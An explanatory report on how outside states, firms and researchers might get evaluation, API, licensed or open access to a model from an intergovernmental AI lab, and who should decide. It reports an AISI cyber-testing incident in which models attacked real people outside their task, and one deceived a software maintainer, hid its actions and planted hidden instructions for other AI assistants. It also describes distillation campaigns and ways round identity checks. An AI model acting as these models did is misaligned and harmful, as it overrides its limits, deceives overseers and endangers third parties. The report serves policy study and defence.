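# Access by Non-Member States, Firms and Researchers to an Internationally Developed AI Model

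## What a joint AI lab is and what outsiders might ask of it

A joint AI lab is an organisation that several governments set up, fund and oversee to build frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. Its member states are the governments that have joined its founding agreement and so have a say in its decisions. An outsider is any state, firm or researcher without membership rights in the lab, such as a neighbouring government that declined to join, a software company or a university group abroad. Outsiders will want some use of what the lab builds, and the members will have to decide what to offer them and who has the authority to approve it.

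Much of the difficulty arises because a trained model can be copied. Training starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, and adjusts those numbers over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips until the network gives useful output. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a file that anyone with access to it can copy. Running the trained model to produce an answer, a piece of code or a plan is called inference. This also takes chips, though far fewer for any one answer than training took. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model on their own machines without paying to train it. They can also alter it with a little more training, including in ways the lab would never have agreed to. Someone who only sends questions to the lab's computers and receives answers can do neither. The lab can also close that person's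 account, but it cannot delete a copy of the weights stored in another country.

There is very little experience with outside access to a joint lab's model. The literature consists mostly of proposals, analogies with older international bodies, and lessons from private AI companies, which have faced the same requests from governments and customers.

### What governments had begun by December 2026

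No group of European governments had a joint frontier model by early December 2026. The closest thing in Europe to a joint lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on 2 December. It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's press release, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the lab will be non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. A trade-press summary, Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. The difference in funding may be the value of the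 public computing time, or just a different way of counting.

EFAI is a real commitment, but it isn't yet a working lab and has no model that outsiders could ask for. Press accounts disagree about its purpose. Telecompaper describes a lab for frontier models that should make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese providers, while Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes a public-private collaboration, launched by the same seven countries, "to foster new European startups". The frontier-lab description looks better supported. Before the launch, MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reported plans for a non-profit "European Frontier AI initiative", probably the same project under an earlier name. Its early research priorities included reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and agentic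 AI (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), both of which frontier labs work on.

Several other European projects are joint and concern AI, and it would be easy to count them as joint labs when they aren't:

- Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden declared in November that they intend to found a centre for military AI in the French city of Rennes, as onvista's *Fünf EU-Länder planen Zentrum für KI in der Verteidigung* (2026) reported. Like-minded states may join, and the centre should be fully running in 2027. Its purpose is to speed up the use of AI in military operations, and there is no mention of a frontier model.
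- The EU opened a tender in July for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres, with up to €10 billion of EU and national money behind them, according to era.gv.at's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Startups, universities and public authorities would use the centres to train, adapt and run models. The governments would be sharing computing power, and no common model comes with it.
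- Nineteen EU countries have started an industrial AI programme worth over €10 billion, as Krempl (2026), in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, reported. The money is for European industrial technologies.
- Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and floated an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Such a body would watch over models that other people build.

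### Two designs on paper

EFAI has barely begun, so a detailed study of access has to rely on proposals. Two of them specify who would belong, who would vote and what non-members would get.

The European one is named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva funded jointly by European states. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, had called for a "CERN for AI", and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out a plan for one. The founding members would be EU countries and their partners in the European Economic Area, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Some research would be done in universities and companies across the member countries, while in-house teams would handle sensitive work, often in secure environments. The lab would cost €30–35 billion over its first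 three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. (EFAI's reported starting money is around a thirtieth of that.) Outsiders' access would tighten as the models grew more dangerous. At first the lab would publish its models for anyone to use. If a model was too dangerous to publish, for instance because it could help with cyberattacks or the misuse of synthetic biology, qualified firms could get the weights under contract in return for funding the lab's programmes. For models that raised extreme security concerns, the lab would keep the weights and run inference for customers itself.

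The philosopher William MacAskill set out the other design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental organisation that built an early worldwide satellite communications network. He defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would contract one or more companies to develop the AI, and members would agree to stop training frontier models outside it. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, so that none could take the model alone. A non-member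 state that has also accepted the limit on training, and has not attacked the members, would be "in good standing". It would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use the AI against its sovereignty. Other non-members would be excluded from all AI-related trade. MacAskill presents the design as work in progress and expects to be wrong about many of the specifics.

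The two designs have different aims, which affect whether an outsider refused access has an alternative. Petropoulos and colleagues want Europe to catch up with American and Chinese companies, so an outsider whom their lab turned away could, at least in principle, buy from one of those companies instead. MacAskill wants at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, to give the developer time to slow down at dangerous moments. An outsider refused by that developer would have no other supplier. Partly for this reason, he offers non-members a lot, so that they gain from the arrangement and have less reason to steal the weights or race to build a rival.

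The two proposals also use different criteria to judge requests for access. In the CERN design, the answer depends mainly on how dangerous the model is, while for MacAskill it depends on how the requesting state has behaved. A working lab would presumably need to consider both, since thieves can still steal the model from a well-behaved government, and a fairly harmless model may not be worth withholding from anybody.

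The line between members and outsiders is less clear than the definitions imply. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a cheaper, partial membership that would give access only to less sensitive work, namely basic research without security implications and products that run in the cloud. Universities and businesses from non-member countries could still take part in particular programmes under strict security rules. MacAskill would let companies buy non-voting equity and receive a share of the profits.

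### Who decides

International organisations that run something technical usually have two layers. A governing body of member states' representatives sets the direction, and a management team under a chief executive or director general runs the organisation. Petropoulos and colleagues point to the European Space Agency as a model. Its Council has strategic oversight, and its Director General has authority over operations.

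In a joint lab, this split gives two kinds of decision about access. Only the member states can take a reserved decision, by a vote in the governing body. Management can take a delegated decision itself, within rules the member states have set. Suppose the member states adopt a rule that any accredited university in a list of countries may pay to use the model. When a university in one of those countries applies, lab staff check the list and open an account without consulting ministers. Adding a country to the list, however, might well require another vote by the member states.

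Having the members vote on everything could invite political interference, which Petropoulos and colleagues worry can stop an institution from functioning. They cite the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council as places where it has got in the way. They also worry that countries with a lot of influence over which programmes get money might favour the ones that help their own industries. Votes on access would create the same temptation, since a government could oppose an applicant simply because it competes with a company back home. But leaving everything to management is also risky. These are public institutions building a technology with military uses, and member governments will have to answer for it if a director sends the weights to the wrong place.

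The CERN blueprint divides decisions by importance. A board of political representatives would appoint the head of the lab, set the terms of membership and approve "significant" decisions about scaling up programmes and spreading their results. A separate panel of independent experts would advise on those decisions, and management would handle daily business and report every quarter. This is a sensible starting point, but "significant" is open to interpretation. Publishing the model's weights would surely qualify, while giving one foreign university an account surely would not. A contract that puts a copy of the weights in a foreign company's data centre might or might not qualify, depending on the model and on who is asking.

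Under MacAskill's proposal, a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold alone, settles most questions, while a few major ones, including the release of weights, need wider agreement. Presumably the company developing the model would make routine decisions under its contract, since MacAskill can hardly intend governments to vote on every customer contract, as a literal reading would require. The development contract would then matter as much as the treaty.

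### What outsiders might ask for

The joint lab is still hypothetical, but demand for access to advanced AI already exists. At the Paris conference where the seven countries presented EFAI, von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, as Hürriyet Daily News reported. As an outsider itself, the EU had to wait three months for access to the most powerful model of Anthropic, an American AI company, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Scientists want access as well. In October the Commission launched RAISE, a scheme through which companies and foundations pledge resources to researchers. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists advanced models among the possible contributions. Google DeepMind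 and the French developer Mistral were among the first to make commitments.

Requests like these come down to four kinds of access.

Evaluation access lets outsiders test or study the model but not use it for their own purposes. A government safety institute in a non-member state would want this access so that, before people in that country start using the model, it can test whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

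An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. With API access, an outsider uses the model over a network while the weights stay on the provider's computers. A small firm that makes hospital software might want this so that its product can summarise patients' notes without the firm owning AI chips.

A licence is a contract that lets a named outsider hold, host or commercialise the model on set terms. A telecoms company in a non-member state might ask for one to run the model in its own data centre and sell services to local customers. An export licence, by contrast, is a government's permission to send controlled goods or knowledge abroad.

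Open release means the lab publishes the weights for anyone to download. A startup that can't afford a licence would welcome this, because it could adapt the model to its own purpose without paying the lab.

The kind of access a researcher needs depends on the task and can change from day to day. A computer scientist studying why the model makes mistakes needs evaluation access. A biologist who wants the model's help with a protein problem is a user, and API access will probably be enough. The distinction matters for what a joint lab promises outsiders. MacAskill's list of benefits for states in good standing includes the chance to buy API access but not the right to test the models. Such a state could send a model questions and read the answers, as any paying customer can, but it would have no claim to further access.

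## Evaluation access for outside researchers and foreign testing bodies

Outside testers can learn more about a model when the lab gives them deeper access to it. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager were among the researchers proposing "structured access", in which the lab keeps the model on its own computers but gives outside testers an interface with more controls than a customer gets. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that limited access was making outside audits less rigorous. They distinguished black-box access (questions and answers only), grey-box access (a partial view of the model's internals) and white-box access (a full view). In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) apply that scale to tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. They find that outside testers still often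 get only black-box access, with little information about the model and only days to work.

### What each level reveals and gives away

At the lowest level of access, a tester sends the model questions and reads the answers. This can reveal obvious weaknesses, including some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. It is less useful for finding out what the model can't do. A model that refuses to explain how to attack a network may lack the ability or may have been trained to refuse. The tester has a better chance of telling which if the lab also shows the chain of thought, the reasoning text the model produces before its answer. But nobody can try every question, so finding no problems is weak evidence that there are none. The tester gets little besides the answers, though someone with enough of them could use them to train a weaker model, which is called distillation.

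The next step is to switch the safeguards off. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Without these, the tester can see what the model is able to do and estimate how much protection the safeguards provide. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access, because the tester sees none of the model's internals. The label makes sense as a description of the method but is a poor guide to the risk because, as they point out, a malicious tester could use the unguarded model in a real cyberattack without seeing its weights.

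Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on examples the tester has chosen. It can bring out abilities that prompting did not, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model could do if misused. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for models that users will be able to modify. A joint lab that planned to license or publish its weights would therefore learn little from a test without fine-tuning. At the same level of access, a lab may show testers the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. These make measurements more precise, but testers can also use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Any method for removing the safeguards would also help an attacker if the tester stored it carelessly.

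Testers with the deepest access can inspect activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it works on an answer. They can look for patterns associated with lying, for instance, or change the activations to provoke behaviour that questions had never triggered. They also get gradients, which show how a small change to the weights would change the output. A skilled tester might use this access to reconstruct parts of the model or, in the extreme case, its weights. Chatham House, discussing the idea of a CERN for AI, reports a related worry that serious testing may require a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues reply that testers can do some of this work through an interface or on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers.

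The quality of an evaluation also depends on how much time and background information testers get. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Two outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed, so an evaluation could be shallow even if the lab gave generous access to the model's internals.

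### How a government's testers get access now

One of those two testers was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so AISI is a foreign tester to them, as a non-member's testing body would be to a joint lab.

AISI gets access by agreement with developers. It tested a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release as part of what it calls an "ongoing collaboration" with Anthropic, and it has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, so its access depends on their continued goodwill. Developers have granted substantial access, letting AISI run their models with the cyber filters off.

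AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members of an international network of government testing institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. If the European lab EFAI ever produced a frontier model, all but the French and EU institutes would be outsiders.

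### The test that went wrong in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that a model under test had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. They had shut down every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started on 25 July.

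The exercise took place on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must complete a task such as finding protected data. AISI carried out 122 runs across seven models. Staff had turned on internet access to give the models what a capable human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

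In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched a software project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. One copy of the model left public messages containing reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later copies found and used them.

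The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. AISI was partly at fault. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the model's limits, and the models had not been told to leave real people alone. Neither mistake fully explains what happened, since Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

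AISI researchers then replayed the incident with a program that imitated the internet, and published the results in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). During long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When allowed to continue the task, it attacked anyway. It did so in every sample even with 16 additions, but in 3 of 25 samples when the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack. Five of the six other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

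A tester who only put questions to Mythos 5 would probably have been reassured. The investigators saw the problem because they could do long runs with the filters off and read the full chain of thought, which often contained bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. They still couldn't establish the cause. Anthropic's safety training may carry over poorly from direct questions to long, difficult tasks, but the investigators would have needed detailed information about the training to check.

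Anthropic also found four incidents in tests built by a private evaluation partner, so it would be unfair to blame all this on one careless institute. The partner had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

### Can management be left to decide?

There is a reasonable case for treating evaluation access as low-risk and leaving it to the lab's management. The weights stay on the lab's computers, and the test takes place in a closed setting, so nobody outside is harmed. Testers want to study the model, not exploit it, and the lab can cut off any who abuse their access. Choosing testers is a technical judgement, which the lab's staff are better placed to make than ministers are. If all of that is true, a vote by the member states on each tester would add little except delay, and a few weeks could use up the whole period before release.

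The point about the weights is mostly right. The July incident did not involve stolen weights, and the lab can require testers who need to see activations and gradients to work under supervision on its premises.

The assumption that testing happens in a closed setting is weaker. Mythos 5 targeted people who had no connection with AISI or Anthropic, and it could reach them because AISI had chosen to give it internet access. A joint lab would have the same problem with more governments involved. If its model attacked a company in one country while another country's institute was testing it, the member states would have to explain why they had allowed the test. This risk justifies setting conditions for testing, but not voting on every tester. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes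 the changes it made before resuming most of its work: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during the runs and a review of how it designs tests. Member states could adopt similar rules once and have management enforce them.

Cutting off access is useful but limited. AISI stopped the runs quickly once it knew about them, but that was three days after the trouble began. A lab also cannot take back what a tester has already learned.

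The argument depends most on its assumption about testers' motives, and AISI is an easy case because it was friendly to the developer and candid about its own mistakes. A harder case would be a capable institute run by a state hostile to several of the members. It would learn roughly what a paying customer could if the safeguards stayed on. With them off, it would have an unrestricted hacking tool for the length of the test, and afterwards it would still know about any software flaws the model had found and any tricks that defeated the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and detailed logs, and think such measures can probably deal with the security risks. But they are writing about companies and their evaluators, and a contract gives much less protection against a government that no foreign court can compel.

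The members might have good reason to let a rival government's experts test the model. A government that fears the model is unlikely to be reassured by a report from the members' allies, and a hostile tester is the least likely to overlook a fault. As a compromise, the rival could write the test questions and an institute that both sides trust could run the tests and return only the scores, though such an institute could be difficult to find.

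Lab staff can judge whether a testing institute is competent, but they have no special insight into whether its government is an adversary or whether offering a test of the model would calm a dispute. Those are foreign policy questions, and an international laboratory has already faced a similar one.

### How CERN decided about Russian scientists

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 Russian and Belarusian scientists were working with CERN. Neither country was a member state, but their institutes took part under cooperation agreements, and Russia also had observer status. CERN's Council, in which each of the 23 member states had one vote, had to decide on their future participation.

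The Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, according to Physics Today (2024). That June, CERN announced that the Council intended to end both agreements when they expired in 2024. The deciding vote came on 15 December 2023, though some press accounts, including Dawn's, date the decision to the June 2022 meeting.

The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) reconstructs that vote, a secret ballot that required a two-thirds majority. Seventeen states voted against continuing, none voted in favour, and Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. The vote may have been closer than the "overwhelming" majority the Geneva Observer describes. The agreements renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave notice. If the two-thirds rule counted all 23 members, ending them took 16 votes, and the Russians would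 have stayed in if two of the seventeen had abstained.

In August 2023, CERN's management told the Council that the number of Russian and Belarusian scientists had dropped to about 850, that 55 of them were critical to running the Large Hadron Collider, its main machine, and that about 100 cases were potential "security problems". By December, the number of these scientists had fallen to about 500. The member states knew the decision might harm the laboratory and went ahead. An ambassador in Geneva told The Geneva Observer that the real discussions had taken place in governments and ministries, and several scientists complained that nobody had listened to them. Chatham House credits CERN's status as an intergovernmental organisation with shielding it from political pressure. That status may help when the pressure comes from outside or from a single state, but here most of the members wanted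 the same thing.

CERN ended cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024, as CERN (2023) had announced. The rule applied to physicists employed by institutes in those countries, so Russians working at institutes elsewhere could stay. CERN also let people change affiliation. Before the November deadline, a CERN spokesman quoted in Dawn put the number of people working with CERN who were still at Russian institutes at fewer than 500.

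A joint lab could divide the work in the same way. Member states would decide which countries' institutions may test the model, and management would check each tester's affiliation and competence. National law may still require nationality checks, since the United States treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. CERN ended cooperation with Russia almost 33 months after suspending its observer status, which would be far too slow for a joint lab. Physicists can wind down an experiment over that period, but a tester using a model without safeguards could do serious damage within hours. Management would need the power to suspend a tester immediately, and member states would decide later whether to make the suspension permanent.

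### Who picks the testers

Even if the members choose the eligible countries, management will still choose among the eligible testers, and it has a motive to prefer lenient ones because a bad result can delay a release and embarrass the director. Even without corruption, a testing firm that hopes to be invited back may soften its report, and a lab that cannot avoid a strict tester can limit it to five days and an ordinary customer's account.

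AISI's record is some evidence against the worry. Its access depends on developers' goodwill, yet Järviniemi and colleagues reported that Mythos 5 made invalid excuses for its actions more often than any other model they tested. Anthropic cooperated with them and published its own analysis, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit evaluator, to review independently. But AISI is part of a government department and doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. A private firm that did would be in a weaker position. The incident was also public by then, so neither side could have kept quiet about it.

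The most direct remedy is to write a right of access into the joint lab's founding agreement. Chatham House similarly doubts that private labs' voluntary promises of access will mean much without hard legal requirements. The EU's code of practice promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access without explaining what that involves, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper partly to fill this gap. They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in ability, and white-box access when a model is a step change or when the decision to release it depends on the result. A founding agreement that promised only "appropriate" access would let the lab's management decide how much to give. The agreement would need to specify who qualifies, what level of access they get for which kind of model, how many days they have and whether they may publish their findings.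 It should also let testers return to the same version of the model, so that others can repeat the work and the lab can't pick the most flattering run.

Every tester given such a right would take up staff time. Technical terms fixed in a treaty could be out of date within a couple of years, so the details would be better in an annex that the members can amend by vote. The right must also have conditions, or the hostile institute would have it too.

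The member states could instead appoint the testers themselves. That would remove the director's conflict of interest but not the governments' own, since they will have paid for the model and will want it to succeed. At least some of the testers should therefore come from outside the membership. The governing body could choose them by lot from institutes in the ten-member network that have the right skills. Member states could keep the power to exclude an institute on security grounds by a vote like CERN's. Excluding a strict tester would then require a majority of governments, whereas a director with a free choice could simply not invite it back.

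## API sales and licensed copies

A paying customer wants the model every working day, perhaps for years, and will build other things on it, whereas a tester needs it for only a few weeks. A joint lab can sell the model's answers over a network (API access) or license others to hold or sell the model. Private AI companies already do both, so there is experience to draw on, though none of it comes from a government-owned lab.

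### What an API customer gets

The customer gets an account and a key, a string of characters that identifies its programs to the lab's computers. The lab keeps the weights and can log every request and answer, so its staff can check later what the customer did. Rate limits cap how much one customer can ask in a minute or a day. The lab can tighten its safeguards overnight without anyone's consent, and it can close the account.

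Labs can use structured access, in which the lab decides how much each user can do, with customers as well as testers, so a lab can sell one model on several sets of terms. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Fable went on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos went to far fewer customers with some of those safeguards removed. OpenAI sorts its cybersecurity customers into tiers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a top tier whose verified members get a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work.

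OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* states that those verified customers must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. But where OpenAI has loosened a filter, it relies more on the customer's promise to follow them. A joint lab that offered foreign firms a less restricted tier would also rely less on filters and more on the firms' promises, and it would need to know those firms well.

### Distillation

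Every answer the lab sells is also a possible training example for distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) learns from many thousands of answers by a stronger one (the teacher). The technique is ordinary and often harmless. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its own larger ones (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). It becomes a problem when a developer distills a competitor's model after paying only for access to it, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all treat as a breach of their terms of service.

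It happens on a very large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had held over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, a count published in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The numbers in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much higher:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
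|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's operation ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so it could have exceeded the February total in under a week.

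How much student models gain from distillation is disputed. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that distilled answers are useful for starting a model off in a new field, but that a great deal of reinforcement learning follows, and the distilled answers matter less as that training grows.

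The two sides disagree about Moonshot's Kimi K3. NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train it, whereas Lambert thinks the timing means Fable 5 probably had no effect. Moonshot may well have taken the data and gained little from it. Still, companies that rebuild their networks of fake accounts after every ban presumably find the models' answers useful.

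Distillation falls well short of stealing the weights, because it helps with only one part of the long process of developing a model. But the teacher model's safeguards don't carry over to the student, which should worry a joint lab. Anthropic also found that distilling a frontier model can help a student towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Blocking questions about pathogens would therefore not be enough to keep dangerous biological abilities from spreading.

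### What labs do about it

The best-tested defence is to hide the model's reasoning. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, trained a small open model on 10,000 answers from a larger one and tested nine ways of making the answers less useful for training. With no defence, the small model solved 67.8% of competition maths problems. When it was trained on final answers without the reasoning, it solved 31.4%. Its programming didn't get worse, probably because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem. Rewording the answers didn't help. Replacing 30% of them with wrong ones mostly made the small model worse at conversation, and a lab that did this to every customer would ruin its own product.

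Those were small, related models, and the attacker made no effort to clean the data. A more skilled attacker would probably get round more of the defences. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) show in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that the same defence can look effective or useless depending on how many questions the attacker can ask, what other data it has and how it uses the interface. They warn that a vague claim of protection can create a false sense of security when a company uses it to satisfy a regulator. The member states of a joint lab would be in the regulator's position, so if management told them that the model resisted distillation, they should ask what sort of attacker the claim assumed.

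The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Jiang's results give little reason to expect this to be very effective, though it leaves other customers' answers unchanged.

Customers can sometimes recover reasoning that a developer has hidden. Claude returned a coded reference in place of its full reasoning, so that the customer's software could continue a conversation without seeing the text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the reasoning. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which was a common way of making Claude reveal its reasoning.

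Labs also look for suspicious patterns. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-identical ones from hundreds of linked accounts are a strong sign of distillation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cyber skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Distillers could likewise switch to a joint lab's model if its safeguards were the weakest on the market. But as Toner points out, many of the measures that catch distillers will also flag honest customers.

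### Knowing who the customer is

Labs can also refuse to sell to customers they don't trust. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and since 2025 it has also refused to sell to companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions like China, wherever those companies operate (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Outlook Business reported in *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* that the ban also covers customers who buy through another company's cloud. When an account looks suspicious, Anthropic can demand proof of identity.

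Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes middlemen who make a business of defeating these checks. They forge identity documents or, when that fails, travel to poorer countries and recruit real people to pass the checks in person. They sell access through "transfer stations", relays that hide where a request came from, at as much as 70–90% below the official price. They can charge so little because they use up free trial credits and sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. The customers include professors, students and hobbyists who only want to use the model. Uren expects government action to have limited effect on such a profitable market.

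Anthropic found that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi models. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, and Anthropic believes the shell company collected the conversations for training.

Most of the 5,380 fake accounts behind Moonshot's relay appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and Japan would be a founding member in MacAskill's design. A list of approved countries would have let those accounts through, so a joint lab would have to check the customer as well as the country, and keep checking after the sale.

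Selling through cloud platforms makes it harder for a joint lab to control who uses its model. A cloud company with thousands of business customers can bring the lab revenue quickly, but it may be the only party that knows who those customers are. Distillers spread their requests over several platforms so that none of them sees the whole pattern. NSA, CISA and FBI therefore want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. A joint lab could require this in its sales contracts and have each platform agree to identify a customer on request. Even so, it should probably assume that some of what it sells to approved customers will end up with people it would have refused.

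### Three kinds of licence

The word "licence" is used loosely in AI sales. OpenAI has waived a "license fee", normally $15 per user a month, for US government bodies, according to its *Expanding AI access US government*. That fee pays for accounts on OpenAI's service, and no agency receives the model. A licence for the model itself can grant permission to host, hold or commercialise it, and these three permissions carry different risks.

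A lab can license a third party to host a copy of its model. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra both directly and through AWS, Amazon's cloud business, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model normally runs in the cloud company's data centres, and the end customer receives only its answers. The technical safeguards are much like those of an API: encrypted storage, limits on which engineers can reach the weights, filters and rate limits. But the host operates some of them, and the lab has only a contract to ensure that the host keeps them running, hands over logs and deletes its copy when the agreement ends.

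A supplier can go further and install a copy of the model on the customer's own premises. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on machines that sit in the customer's data centre and can run without any internet connection. Banks and governments like this because their data stays in the building. Without a connection, however, the supplier sees no logs and can't update a filter or switch the model off remotely. Some technical protection is still possible. Certain AI chips can keep a model encrypted while it runs, so that even the machine's owner can't easily read out the weights, and the software can stop working unless the supplier renews a key. If the customer receives the bare file, the lab has no technical protection and must rely on the customer's promise not to copy or retrain the model. It would need inspectors to find out whether the customer keeps that promise.

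The right to commercialise a model allows a company to build it into products and sell them, whether or not the company has its own copy. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, under an agreement the two companies announced in October 2025. It sells the models to its cloud customers and builds them into its office software. The safeguards on this right are almost all contract terms, which set which customers the holder may serve, for what purposes, and whether it may pass the right on. A joint lab that granted such a right would let a company choose many of the outsiders who use the lab's model. MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, counts passing intellectual property and the right to commercialise to a company as a major decision.

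One contract can let a firm both hold a copy of the model and use it commercially. The CERN blueprint's contracts with qualified firms would probably have to allow both, since a firm would be unlikely to fund the lab's programmes for a copy it couldn't make money from. The members could still grant the two permissions separately, for instance by letting a firm sell a medical product that runs on the lab's computers.

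### What good standing would buy

MacAskill is the only one of the two designers to promise non-member states access as part of a bargain. The draft treaty puts the limit on training that a state in good standing must verifiably respect at 10^27 arithmetic operations per model, unless the project allows more. (The members would decide whether a state qualified.)

It is unclear how much access the state would get in return, because he describes the benefit in two ways. In his summary, he promises "cheap restricted API access". The draft treaty in the appendix lets these states buy API access to models the project has "chosen to make open-access". This presumably means models the project has put on general sale, since a state wouldn't need to buy API access to weights it could download.

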